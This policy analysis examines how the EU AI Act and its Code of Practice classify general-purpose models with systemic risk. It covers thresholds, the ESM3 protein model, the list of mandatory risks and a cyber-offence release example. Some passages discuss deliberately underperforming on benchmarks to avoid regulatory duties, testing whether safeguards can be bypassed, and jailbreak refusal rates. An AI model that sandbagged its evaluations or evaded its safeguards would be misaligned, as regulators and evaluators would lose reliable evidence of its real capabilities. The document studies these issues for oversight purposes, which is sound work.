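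Other critics object to the measure itself. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, argues that relying on one number departs from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should treat different technical methods alike. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* adds that risk depends on more than capability. Cohere develops language models and has an interest in where the threshold is set, but the point is sound, because a mediocre model can do a lot of damage if many hospitals use it for a task it does badly.

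### Test scores as an alternative

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, another of the studies for the Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest replacing the presumption's indirect measure with tests on established benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions, difficult mathematics and programming tasks. They then combine the scores into one number by principal component analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying factors behind many results. In earlier research that they cite, three such factors accounted for 97% of the variation between models.

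Under this proposal, a model has high-impact capabilities if its combined benchmark score reaches that of a reference model. To save work, evaluators would not run the full set of benchmarks on models that do poorly on individual ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues would update the benchmarks and the reference model every six months.

The choice of reference model determines how many companies have the extra duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, released in May 2024, as an illustration and left the actual choice to the enforcement authority. GPT-4o scored 127 on the index in Kaplan's article, 22 points behind o3, which has since fallen behind the best models. If the authority used GPT-4o as the reference today, the class would probably include many models that are far from the most advanced.

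Test scores are also easier to manipulate than compute. A company that wants to avoid the duties could deliberately make its model answer some questions wrongly, and the study includes measures against this. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a trigger that combines safety tests with capability tests. This would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's position that safety measures cannot keep a model out of the class.

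All of these benchmarks assume that the model can read a question. Some models with potentially dangerous abilities cannot.

### ESM3, a model that designs proteins

ESM3, which the US company EvolutionaryScale introduced in June 2024, works with proteins instead of text. A user can enter part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, part of its three-dimensional structure or keywords about its function, and the model fills in the rest. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) describe using ESM3 to design a fluorescent protein whose sequence is only 58% identical to that of the closest known one. They estimate that natural proteins this different are separated by more than 500 million years of evolution.

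The same skill could help someone make a biological weapon. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that providers of such models should assess and reduce this danger. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They describe these judgements as subjective and did no experiments to check them. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who consider today's biological tools unlikely to increase the real-world risk.

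The version that anyone can download probably poses even less risk. According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed data on viruses from the training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US list of dangerous agents and toxins. ESM3 is therefore more useful as a test of the law than as an example of a proven danger. If a later protein model is dangerous, the same provisions will determine whether its provider has to act.

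Hayes and colleagues trained the model in three sizes, and their figures agree closely with the formula for language models.

| Version | Training tokens | Training compute | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | about 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP | Free download |
| 7.7 billion parameters | about 550 billion | 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP | Through the company's servers |
| 98.5 billion parameters | about 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP | Through the company's servers |

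The largest version used about a ninth of the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Qureshi and colleagues mistakenly give its compute figure, 1.07 × 10^24, for the smallest version, which used about 400 times less. This mistake affects their argument. They stress the danger of the small version because anyone can copy it and run it without supervision, but the large version has the high compute figure and the best results. Hayes and colleagues found that the larger models were much better at the hardest design tasks.

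### Is a protein model "general-purpose"?

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk only if it is a general-purpose model. Article 3 requires such a model to have "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 can predict a protein's structure, suggest a sequence that folds into a given shape, and design new proteins with a given function. A biochemist would probably call these distinct tasks, but they could count as variations on one task if "task" is defined more broadly.

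The recitals don't settle whether ESM3 is general enough to count as a general-purpose AI model. Under Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data count as sufficiently general, which would include even the smallest ESM3 model. Recital 99 gives generative models as a typical example and mentions text, audio, images and video as their output, but not proteins.

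The Commission's guidelines are much clearer, and they suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose AI model. Under their indicative test, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission reasons that language allows a model to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output offers such a wide range of capabilities. ESM3 produces no human language, so all three versions fail the output part of the test. Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest version passes the compute part by a factor of ten, but only the largest version passes it, and the open version falls short by a factor of 37.

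*A framework for general-purpose AI model categorisation*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes measuring generality in four areas, including comprehension and logical reasoning. ESM3 would probably do badly on this measure too, since it can't hold a conversation or follow an argument.

The guidelines are not binding and call for a case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could still treat ESM3 as general-purpose. It has good reasons to hesitate, however. Chapter V was written for models on which companies build products of all kinds, and most people would describe a protein model as a specialist tool. If skill at many tasks within one science were enough, an advanced weather model might also qualify, even though the guidelines list models of weather and physical systems as examples of excluded models.

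### ESM3 under Annex XIII

If the Commission accepted that ESM3 is general-purpose, it would then have to consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Qureshi and colleagues rely on two features, the model's type of data and its advanced capabilities, but applying all seven criteria gives a more mixed result.

| Criterion | ESM3 | Does it favour designation? |
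|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 1.4 to 98.5 billion | Partly, for the largest version |
| (b) Quality or size of the data | 2.78 billion natural proteins; 771 billion unique tokens | Partly: huge for biology, small next to language models |
| (c) Training compute | At most 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| (d) Types of input and output | Protein sequence, structure and function | Yes: the Annex mentions biological sequences |
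| (e) Benchmarks, adaptability, autonomy and tools | Strong results on several protein tasks; does not act on its own | Partly |
| (f) Reach among businesses | Specialist research tool | Probably not |
| (g) Registered end users | Mainly researchers | Probably not |

The best argument rests on criterion (d), which refers to state-of-the-art thresholds "for each modality" (type of data) and gives biological sequences as an example. The Commission could therefore compare ESM3 with other biology models instead of with chatbots. Hayes and colleagues report that ESM3 predicted protein structures more accurately than ESMFold, an earlier specialised model, with an average score of 0.895 against 0.865. But lawmakers may not have had protein models in mind, since the criterion could just as well refer to a language model that also accepts DNA or protein sequences.

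The Commission would have to weigh this evidence against the model's low scores on compute and reach. It could legally do so, because the criteria have no fixed weights and designation is meant for models that the threshold misses. A provider challenging the decision in court would probably focus on the earlier question of whether the model is general-purpose.

Qureshi and colleagues regard designation as the easiest short-term solution and would combine it with new guidelines that drop or relax the language requirement. They also consider amending Article 51 to let the Commission designate a model on the Annex XIII criteria even if it isn't general-purpose. That would take longer but remove the weakest point in the case for designation. Their last option is to use other laws, such as EU export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. This would leave the AI Act's concept of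 a general-purpose model intact, but export controls do little about people already in the EU.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a separate US reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, as Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains. This rule was simpler than the EU's because it did not depend on whether a model was general-purpose. The largest ESM3 exceeded the threshold tenfold, but the two smaller versions, including the one that is free to download, fell below it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

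### Users as a criterion

The last two criteria in Annex XIII matter more for a widely used language model than for ESM3. The Annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, but it sets no figure for end users. Reaching 10,000 business users does not automatically put a model in the systemic-risk class, because the presumption concerns only one of the seven criteria and the Commission still has to make a decision.

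Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) explain in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* why user numbers deserve separate attention. A chatbot that tends to argue against a certain policy may slightly influence each person who asks about that policy. With a few hundred users this hardly matters, but with millions it could affect public debate. This can happen even if the model isn't advanced and nobody misuses it. Röttger and colleagues consider such harms less severe than those the most capable models might cause, but "almost certainly materialising right now".

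Röttger and colleagues propose that companies report every month how many people use each general-purpose model they offer. A person would count as a user after sending more than a set number of requests. Companies that sell model access to other businesses would report their direct customers, and those customers would report the users of their own products. The authority would add up the figures for each model and compare the total with a threshold, which Röttger and colleagues expect to be in the millions. The total would count some people twice, but public substitutes such as download figures or internet searches would be much less accurate. Surveys wouldn't help either, because most people who use ChatGPT don't know which model they are using.

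Their definition of reach covers only people who interact with a model directly. They leave out everyone who merely sees its output or is subject to a decision based on it, because otherwise almost every internet user would count. In the recruitment example, the supermarket's recruiters would count as users of Mistral AI's model, but the applicants it ranks would not. A model could therefore influence hundreds of thousands of job applications while appearing to have only a few thousand users.

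Even that limited count does not affect the 10^25 FLOP presumption, which depends only on the compute used to train the model. A model's use in society can bring it into the systemic-risk class only if the Commission designates it. To do so on that basis, the Commission would need reliable user numbers. Röttger and colleagues propose monthly reports but leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand them.

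## How the Code of Practice arrived at four mandatory risks

A provider of a model classed as having systemic risk still has to work out which risks to assess, because Article 55 doesn't list them and it is debatable whether most harms to society meet the definition in Article 3(65). The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code therefore wrote a list of risks that every signatory must assess. The list had six risks in November 2024 and four in July 2025. Discrimination was on it in the first two drafts, but the chairs removed it in the third.

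### Three drafts

In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and their fellow chairs proposed six risks that signatories would have to treat as systemic:

- cyber offence, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- loss of control over powerful autonomous models;
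- the use of models to automate AI research, which could speed up development in unpredictable ways;
- persuasion and manipulation, including large-scale disinformation and loss of trust in the media;
- large-scale illegal discrimination.

Signatories could add other risks, and the draft suggested several, including major accidents, large-scale surveillance and harm to the environment. The chairs had not yet decided what makes a risk systemic and asked participants which criteria to use. They also asked what to do about AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

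The chairs received 354 responses. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, wanted a broader entry on discrimination. CDT (2024) asked the chairs to drop the words "large-scale" and to weigh each risk's probability and severity openly, using evidence.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) had five mandatory risks, because the chairs had merged automated AI research into "loss of human oversight". Discrimination stayed on the list, with a more precise description that covered models that employers, banks or authorities use widely in important automated decisions, and models that pass illegal patterns on to many downstream products. The description left out deliberate misuse. The recruitment tool fits it well, since a bias in Mistral AI's model could reach applicants through every hiring product built on it.

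Signatories would also have committed to considering a second group of risks, which included privacy violations, abuse images and the danger of many services depending on a few models. They would not have had to treat these risks as systemic.

The second draft also contained the criteria missing from the first. Some came from Article 3(65), and others described how a harm unfolds, such as whether it is fast or irreversible. Under three practical criteria, major international frameworks should recognise the risk, model providers should be able to assess it meaningfully, and earlier work should have shown that at least some aspects of it can be assessed. By keeping discrimination on the list, the chairs implied that it met these criteria well enough.

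Under the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), signatories would select the systemic risks "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation". Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) report in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that only CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation remained compulsory. They quote a long list of optional risks, including risks to non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, the environment and the stability of the financial system. Two of the three belonged to the drafting group, and Caroli had helped to write the Act as a parliamentary adviser.

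The third draft also discouraged providers from choosing the optional risks. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark on Fundamental Rights* (2025) explains that providers were to select an optional risk only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities. Even then, they could decide whether to define risk tiers for it.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
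|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Open route |
| Privacy | Optional | Signatories must consider it | Optional | Open route |
| Child abuse images and non-consensual intimate images | Undecided | Signatories must consider it | Optional | Open route |
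| Harm to the environment | Optional | Signatories must consider it | Optional | Open route |

Discrimination is thus the only one of these fundamental-rights risks that lost mandatory status. Privacy and abuse images never had it.

### The two routes in the final text

Measure 2.1 of the final text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, requires signatories to identify systemic risks in two ways. The "open route" in the last column is one of them.

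The fixed route consists of the four specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4. A signatory must assess them for every systemic-risk model, whatever it thinks of their relevance:

- **CBRN:** enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to develop such weapons.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
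- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers.

On the open route, a signatory looks for further systemic risks in three steps. It lists the potentially systemic risks that its model could pose, analyses the characteristics and sources of each, and decides on this basis which are systemic.

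The list in the first step must draw on the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix also names examples that signatories "will draw upon":

- major accidents and damage to critical infrastructure or sectors;
- harm to public mental health;
- discrimination, violations of privacy or data protection, and limits on free expression and access to information;
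- harm to the environment or to non-human welfare;
- threats to democratic processes and to economic security;
- concentration of power;
- content that is false, illegal, hateful, violent or radicalising, such as child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

Appendix 1.2 lists the characteristics used to filter risks in the second step. The three "essential" ones are the conditions of Article 3(65): specificity to high-impact capabilities, impact on the Union market and spread along the value chain. The six "contributing" ones are that the risk grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, materialises quickly, sets off other harms, is hard to reverse, and lets a few people or events cause disproportionate damage. The appendix doesn't specify how many contributing characteristics a risk needs.

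The final text requires more of signatories than the third draft did. Signatories must now draw on the Appendix 1.1 examples when they compile their lists of risks, whereas before they could treat the examples as optional. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by ALLAI, which took part in the drafting, describes the five types as the basis on which signatories must identify risks. The final text also adds public mental health and concentration of power, which are not in the optional list that Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues quote. However, it keeps the filter that CDT criticised in March.

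### Large-scale discrimination on the open route

Suppose Mistral AI, which has signed the Code, is about to release a new systemic-risk model. Early tests suggest the model rates job applicants lower when their names point to a certain ethnic origin.

Mistral AI has to put discrimination on its list of candidate risks because Appendix 1.1 names it and the company has evidence of it. It must also take into account what it knows about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel. The same applies to any complaint from the software company that its recruitment tool ranks people unfairly. Mistral AI must consider recruitment even though it sells no recruitment software, because under the chapter's recitals an assessment should include the software into which others can reasonably be expected to build the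 model.

In the second step, much of the evidence supports treating the risk as systemic. Appendix 1.3 lists "discriminatory bias" and the number of users among the possible sources of systemic risk. The harm grows with the model's reach, one flawed model can affect many applicants, and the damage is hard to undo because rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected. But these points concern sources and contributing characteristics, and the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities.

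Mistral AI may drop discrimination as a risk at the third step. It could argue that its older and smaller models show the same bias, so the risk doesn't come from the new model's advanced capabilities. That would be a serious argument, if the tests supported it, on the marginal reading of the definition, which concerns what the most advanced models add. A critic could reply with the dialect research that CDT cites, in which larger models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but could also be more prejudiced against it.

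If Mistral AI drops the risk, it doesn't have to explain much. Measure 7.3 requires the company's Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office before release, to describe the *process* it used to look for risks of the Appendix 1.1 types. The measure also requires a justification concerning the risks the company found to be systemic, but it doesn't expressly require a list of rejected candidates or a reason for each rejection. A report that never mentioned discrimination might therefore satisfy the wording, although the AI Office would have good reason to ask about the omission.

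If Mistral AI keeps the risk, it must do much the same work as for the four specified risks: write scenarios of how the harm could happen, evaluate the model, estimate the harm's probability and severity, and monitor the model after release. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

For the four specified risks, signatories must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. The one concession for other risks is that signatories may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For discrimination, for example, Mistral AI could set a maximum difference between the scores its model gives to identical applications under different names. A company can avoid all this work only at the third step, where it relies on its own judgement and has little to report.

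When the Commission designates a model because of its reach, the filter could let the provider exclude harms that this reach makes worse. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, which its developer says used too little compute for the presumption to apply. The Commission could still designate it because of its user numbers. Under the third draft, they argue, DeepSeek could then have signed the Code and done nothing about the harmful bias that testers had found in R1. Under the final text, DeepSeek would have to list that bias as a candidate, but it could object that the bias isn't specific to high-impact capabilities.

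### The case that the list leaves a gap

Eight of the Act's negotiators quickly opposed the third draft, in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, published on 25 March 2025. Most were current or former members of the European Parliament, from several political groups, and one had represented the Council. They objected that the draft made it voluntary to address risks to fundamental rights and democracy, which they had never intended. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter whose sixteen signatories include Article 19 and the Ada Lovelace Institute, supported them.

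The negotiators' legal argument is that the chairs confused the question of which models belong in the systemic-risk class with the question of which risks providers must assess. In their view, capabilities help to decide whether a model is in the class, but once it is, its provider must assess all the systemic risks it poses, including those that come from wide use. Recital 110 supports them, because it names discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. Article 3(65) is harder to reconcile with their view, since it makes high-impact capabilities part of the definition of systemic *risk* and not only of the class of models. The negotiators were also writing a year after the Act's adoption, and their interpretation doesn't bind a court.

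CDT finds better support elsewhere in the Act. The serious incidents that providers must report include breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. It would be strange if a provider had to report such a breach afterwards but never had to look for the risk beforehand. CDT also points to Article 41, which lets the Commission write its own specifications if a technical standard does not adequately address fundamental rights, and argues that a code of practice with the same defect should not be acceptable either.

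Critics also dispute that other laws can address the optional risks. The third draft justified the change partly by saying that these risks were "better addressed" by the Act's rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act. CDT answers that a product can contain a systemic-risk model without being a high-risk AI system. The DSA's duty to assess risks applies only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act requires no assessment of fundamental-rights risks. Whether the GDPR applies to a model depends on the case.

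CDT argues that even where the high-risk rules apply, as they will to recruitment software, they miss bias in the underlying model because the product's maker can't redesign that model. This slightly overstates the problem, since the software company could hide applicants' names from the model, test its rankings for bias or buy a different model. But it can't retrain Mistral AI's model, and every other customer would have to deal with the same flaw separately. The civil society letter makes the point more generally, tracing fundamental-rights risks to how developers pre-train and fine-tune their models.

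Scholars tend to find fault with the Act as well as the Code. Hacker and colleagues criticise Article 3(65) for its restriction to the most advanced models. The chairs had no power to change that restriction, and a longer list of risks in the Code would have left it in place.

### The case for a short list

The chairs also started from the law. In their statement accompanying the final text, they called specificity to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition of systemic risk, and mentioned difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. A voluntary code can't add duties that the Act doesn't contain, and a company that thought the list went further than the Act could refuse to sign. All three drafts stated that a gap in the Code doesn't relieve a provider of its responsibility for systemic risks, so the short list was not meant to limit the duties in Article 55.

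Severity is a further reason. One of the chairs' drafting principles was to set stricter measures for "uncertain risks of severe harm". A biological attack could kill many people before anyone corrected the model that made it possible. Discrimination is already happening and does great harm in total, but a developer can reduce it after release, and victims can in principle go to court. On this view, it makes sense to reserve the strictest process, including a possible decision not to release the model, for harms that nobody can repair later.

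A short list is also easier to enforce. If every signatory must assess the same four risks, the AI Office can compare their tests and see who has done less. With twenty mandatory risks, companies might assess each one superficially. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, warned that needlessly complex provisions would use up "finite risk management resources".

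It is more doubtful whether a model provider can assess discrimination at all. Whether discrimination is illegal depends on the job, the applicant and national law, and Mistral AI may know nothing about these. So it seems reasonable to ask the employer and the maker of the recruitment tool to check the result. But in December the chairs had considered whether model providers could assess each risk, and they kept discrimination on the list. Their criteria also allowed for risks that a model provider can assess but not reduce. Difficulty of assessment can't by itself explain why discrimination became optional three months later, especially since harmful manipulation, which is hardly easier to measure, stayed on the list.

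Convenience for companies seems to have played a part. The civil society letter quotes the chairs as saying they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks "many companies are already using". Critics saw this as giving in to industry. It can also be a sensible way to get a voluntary code adopted, since a longer list would have protected nobody if the main developers had refused to sign it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly considers that the final chapter goes far beyond current industry practice and could improve safety if enough companies adopt it.

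Not all companies supported the short list, however. After the first draft, Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, warned that work on the chosen categories would draw resources away from risks with better recent evidence. It objected to the selection again after the third draft and wanted companies to focus on more immediate concerns.

The argument from existing law has weakened since March 2025. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's high-risk requirements, so one of the protections the chairs relied on does not yet apply to recruitment tools. Data protection and equality law do apply to the employer, but neither requires Mistral AI to test its model for bias against job applicants before release.

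The case for a short list therefore justifies giving weapons and cyberattacks the most demanding treatment. It is a much weaker reason to let a company leave discrimination out of its risk assessment without explaining why, because a written explanation would take little work and would give the AI Office something to check.

### Have companies gone beyond the four?

The open route matters only if companies use it to identify further risks, and their earlier frameworks give some reason to doubt that they will. The civil society letter reviewed the company frameworks that the chairs had used as models, including those of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found only one, which it did not name, that set out to deal meaningfully with human rights and child abuse content. Google's and Meta's frameworks left out bias and discrimination. But the companies wrote these documents before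 the Code existed, when nobody required them to consider the examples in Appendix 1.1.

A template from August 2025 suggests how a company might approach the task now. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, wrote it for an imaginary developer and based it mainly on the Code's safety chapter. The template covers the four specified risks and leaves room for others, but its stated aim is to address potentially catastrophic risks. A developer with this aim would probably look harder for other catastrophic risks than for harms such as unfair rankings of job applicants.

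Neither the template nor the frameworks of early 2025 can show whether a signatory has since identified a fifth systemic risk. The AI Office can tell, because signatories must give it unredacted access to their frameworks and a Model Report for each systemic-risk model.

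## From model tests to a release decision: cyber attack as a worked example

Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory may release a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable by limits it has set itself. It carries out the full assessment at least once before release and runs lighter tests along the way, for example when training compute passes a certain amount. Cyber offence, one of the four risks every signatory must assess, is a good example because outside testers have published detailed results for recent models.

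### Scenarios and background evidence

Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios and leaves their number and detail to the company. The Code's description of cyber offence suggests at least two. In one, the model helps people who could not otherwise mount an attack, such as a criminal gang without an expert hacker that breaks into a hospital's network and demands a ransom. In the other, the model makes skilled attackers more dangerous, such as a state-backed group that runs hundreds of copies at once to look for flaws in software that power companies use.

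The choice of scenarios affects what the company has to test. For the hospital scenario, it needs to know how much the model helps a beginner, and for the power company scenario, what the model can do alone and how cheaply.

Measure 3.1 adds evidence that doesn't come from the model. For the hospital scenario, this could include records of past ransom attacks, interviews with hospital security staff and a survey of what rival models can do. The company must use this evidence when it designs its tests.

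### What the tests must look like

Under Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3, the tests must be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. They must include open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected abilities. The company can also use question sets, simulations, adversarial testing and "uplift" studies, which compare people working with and without the model. The results should be accurate, reproducible by other researchers, and a reasonable guide to what the model does outside the test.

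A low score can mean that the model lacks a skill or that the testers failed to bring it out. The Code therefore has rules on "elicitation", which means getting a model to show everything it can do. Testers must be at least as good at this as the attackers in the scenario, and they must give the model the kind of tools it will have in real products. They must also minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms, and check whether its safeguards can be bypassed.

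The company must involve independent external evaluators as well as its own staff. It may go without them if the model is no riskier than an earlier one under a rule in Appendix 2, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the latter case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The company must give external evaluators:

- access to the model, including, as appropriate, its written reasoning, its internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards;
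- information such as the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and earlier test results;
- enough time, for which the Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases;
- enough computing power and engineering support.

The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' permission. Terms such as "adequate" and "as appropriate" still leave plenty of room for argument about how much of the model's internals an evaluator may inspect.

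### The Zero Energy test

One example of what such evaluations can establish comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body with no role in enforcing the AI Act. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published in December 2026, describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help.

The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The aim, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was to find out whether a model can discover a way in when nobody has planted one. Each run began on a machine connected to the network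 but with no login for the company's Windows systems. AISI told the model to gain administrative control of the research section and gave it no further guidance.

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that a technical fault unrelated to the model stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Much of the result's value comes from the failures of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which show that the network was not simply easy. As recently as April 2026, AISI reported the first model to complete its simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

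Zorz lists several conditions that made the attack easier than it would be in reality. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team watched for intruders. One Windows security feature was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and a configuration error gave the models better initial access than AISI had intended. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, so it differs from those of most organisations.

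In other respects the test may understate the danger, since better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models help a human attacker, so the test provides good evidence about what a model can do alone but very little about the gang attacking the hospital. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. The five hours in that headline presumably refer to a fast run, since the median was three times as long.

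### From a test result to an estimate of risk

Under Measures 3.3 and 3.4, the company must work out the steps by which the harm could happen and estimate its probability and severity. A very simple model of the hospital scenario would be:

successful attacks per year = attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that the model can break in × chance that the defenders fail to stop it

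With invented figures of 1,000 attempts and chances of 10%, 50% and 20%, this gives 10 successful attacks a year. The Zero Energy result concerns the chance that the model can break in. If that chance rises from 50% to almost 100%, the estimate roughly doubles, to about 20.

AISI's test provides no figures for the other terms, because it had neither safeguards nor active defenders. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, gives some idea of the defenders' chances. It shows that a model can become much better at breaking in without becoming much better at staying hidden. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of Irregular's tasks on finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on evasion tasks the two models scored 52% and 51% respectively.

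The Code lets a signatory call a risk "moderate" or place it in a grid of probability and impact instead of giving a numerical estimate. That is reasonable when nobody knows how many people will attempt an attack, but one company may rate a risk "moderate" when another would rate it "high".

### Tiers, safeguards and the decision to release

Measure 4.1 requires the company to describe and justify, in a standing safety framework, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. For cyber offence, the company must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. If the model reaches the highest tier, the company must therefore add another.

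OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity is a real example of such a tier. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

Zero Energy comes close to the second description. But Irregular had earlier concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible, because Zero Energy lacked some protections and Irregular's targets may have been harder. So even a tier defined in measurable terms can depend on what the company counts as "hardened".

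The Code requires a safety margin for such doubts, which must allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. OpenAI followed this approach with Astra, writing before the release that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level.

Under Measure 4.2, a company can release a model that reaches a tier if safeguards make the risk acceptable. The framework must describe which safeguards the company would need at each tier. If the safeguards don't make the risk acceptable, the company must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT users within days.

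The safeguards matter a great deal for a model this capable. OpenAI ran a set of "jailbreak" tests, which try to trick the model into helping with a cyber attack. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of avoiding a refusal, the chance of at least one success would be:

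1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

Real attempts are not independent, and one answer is seldom enough for a serious attack. OpenAI also retests the model against jailbreaks it found earlier, monitors users, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. A company that releases its model for download can't monitor users this way, and the Code requires it to take that into account when it chooses safeguards.

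### The report and monitoring after release

The company must send its Model Report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version with its reasons for releasing the model.

The full report must explain why the company considers the risk acceptable and under what conditions that would change. It must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the model at full strength. It must include the relevant test results, any available reports by external evaluators and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can use these samples to see whether a model failed for lack of skill or because a software bug interrupted it.

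Companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if their reasons for release no longer hold. New test results can require an update. If a company had released a model because it seemed unable to defeat a hardened network, a result like AISI's would undermine that reasoning. OpenAI's position is probably different, since it had already allowed that Astra might be at the Critical level.

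Measure 3.5 requires the company to keep collecting evidence after release. The company can look at user feedback, known malware and public forums, and it must monitor the model inside its own products. OpenAI must therefore monitor Astra in ChatGPT, but the Code has no equivalent rule for products that other companies build on the model.

The company must also give an "adequate number" of external evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model on the market, to that version's written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

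### How much depends on capability alone

The number of attempts in the hospital formula depends on who uses the model and how many people have access to it, but the tiers don't have to reflect either factor. Under Measure 4.1, the company must base the tiers on capabilities and "may additionally" include tendencies, risk estimates or other measures. It may use other criteria instead of capabilities only for risks outside the mandatory four.

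Several other provisions concern how people use a model and what happens as a result, but most leave the company a choice.

| Provision | What it adds | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.2: evaluations | The model's effects | Companies must test "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", so effects are not always required |
| Recital (b) and Appendix 3.2: products | Software and tools around the model | Testers must match the expected use |
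| Measure 3.1: background evidence | Surveys and interviews with affected people | One of eight suggested methods |
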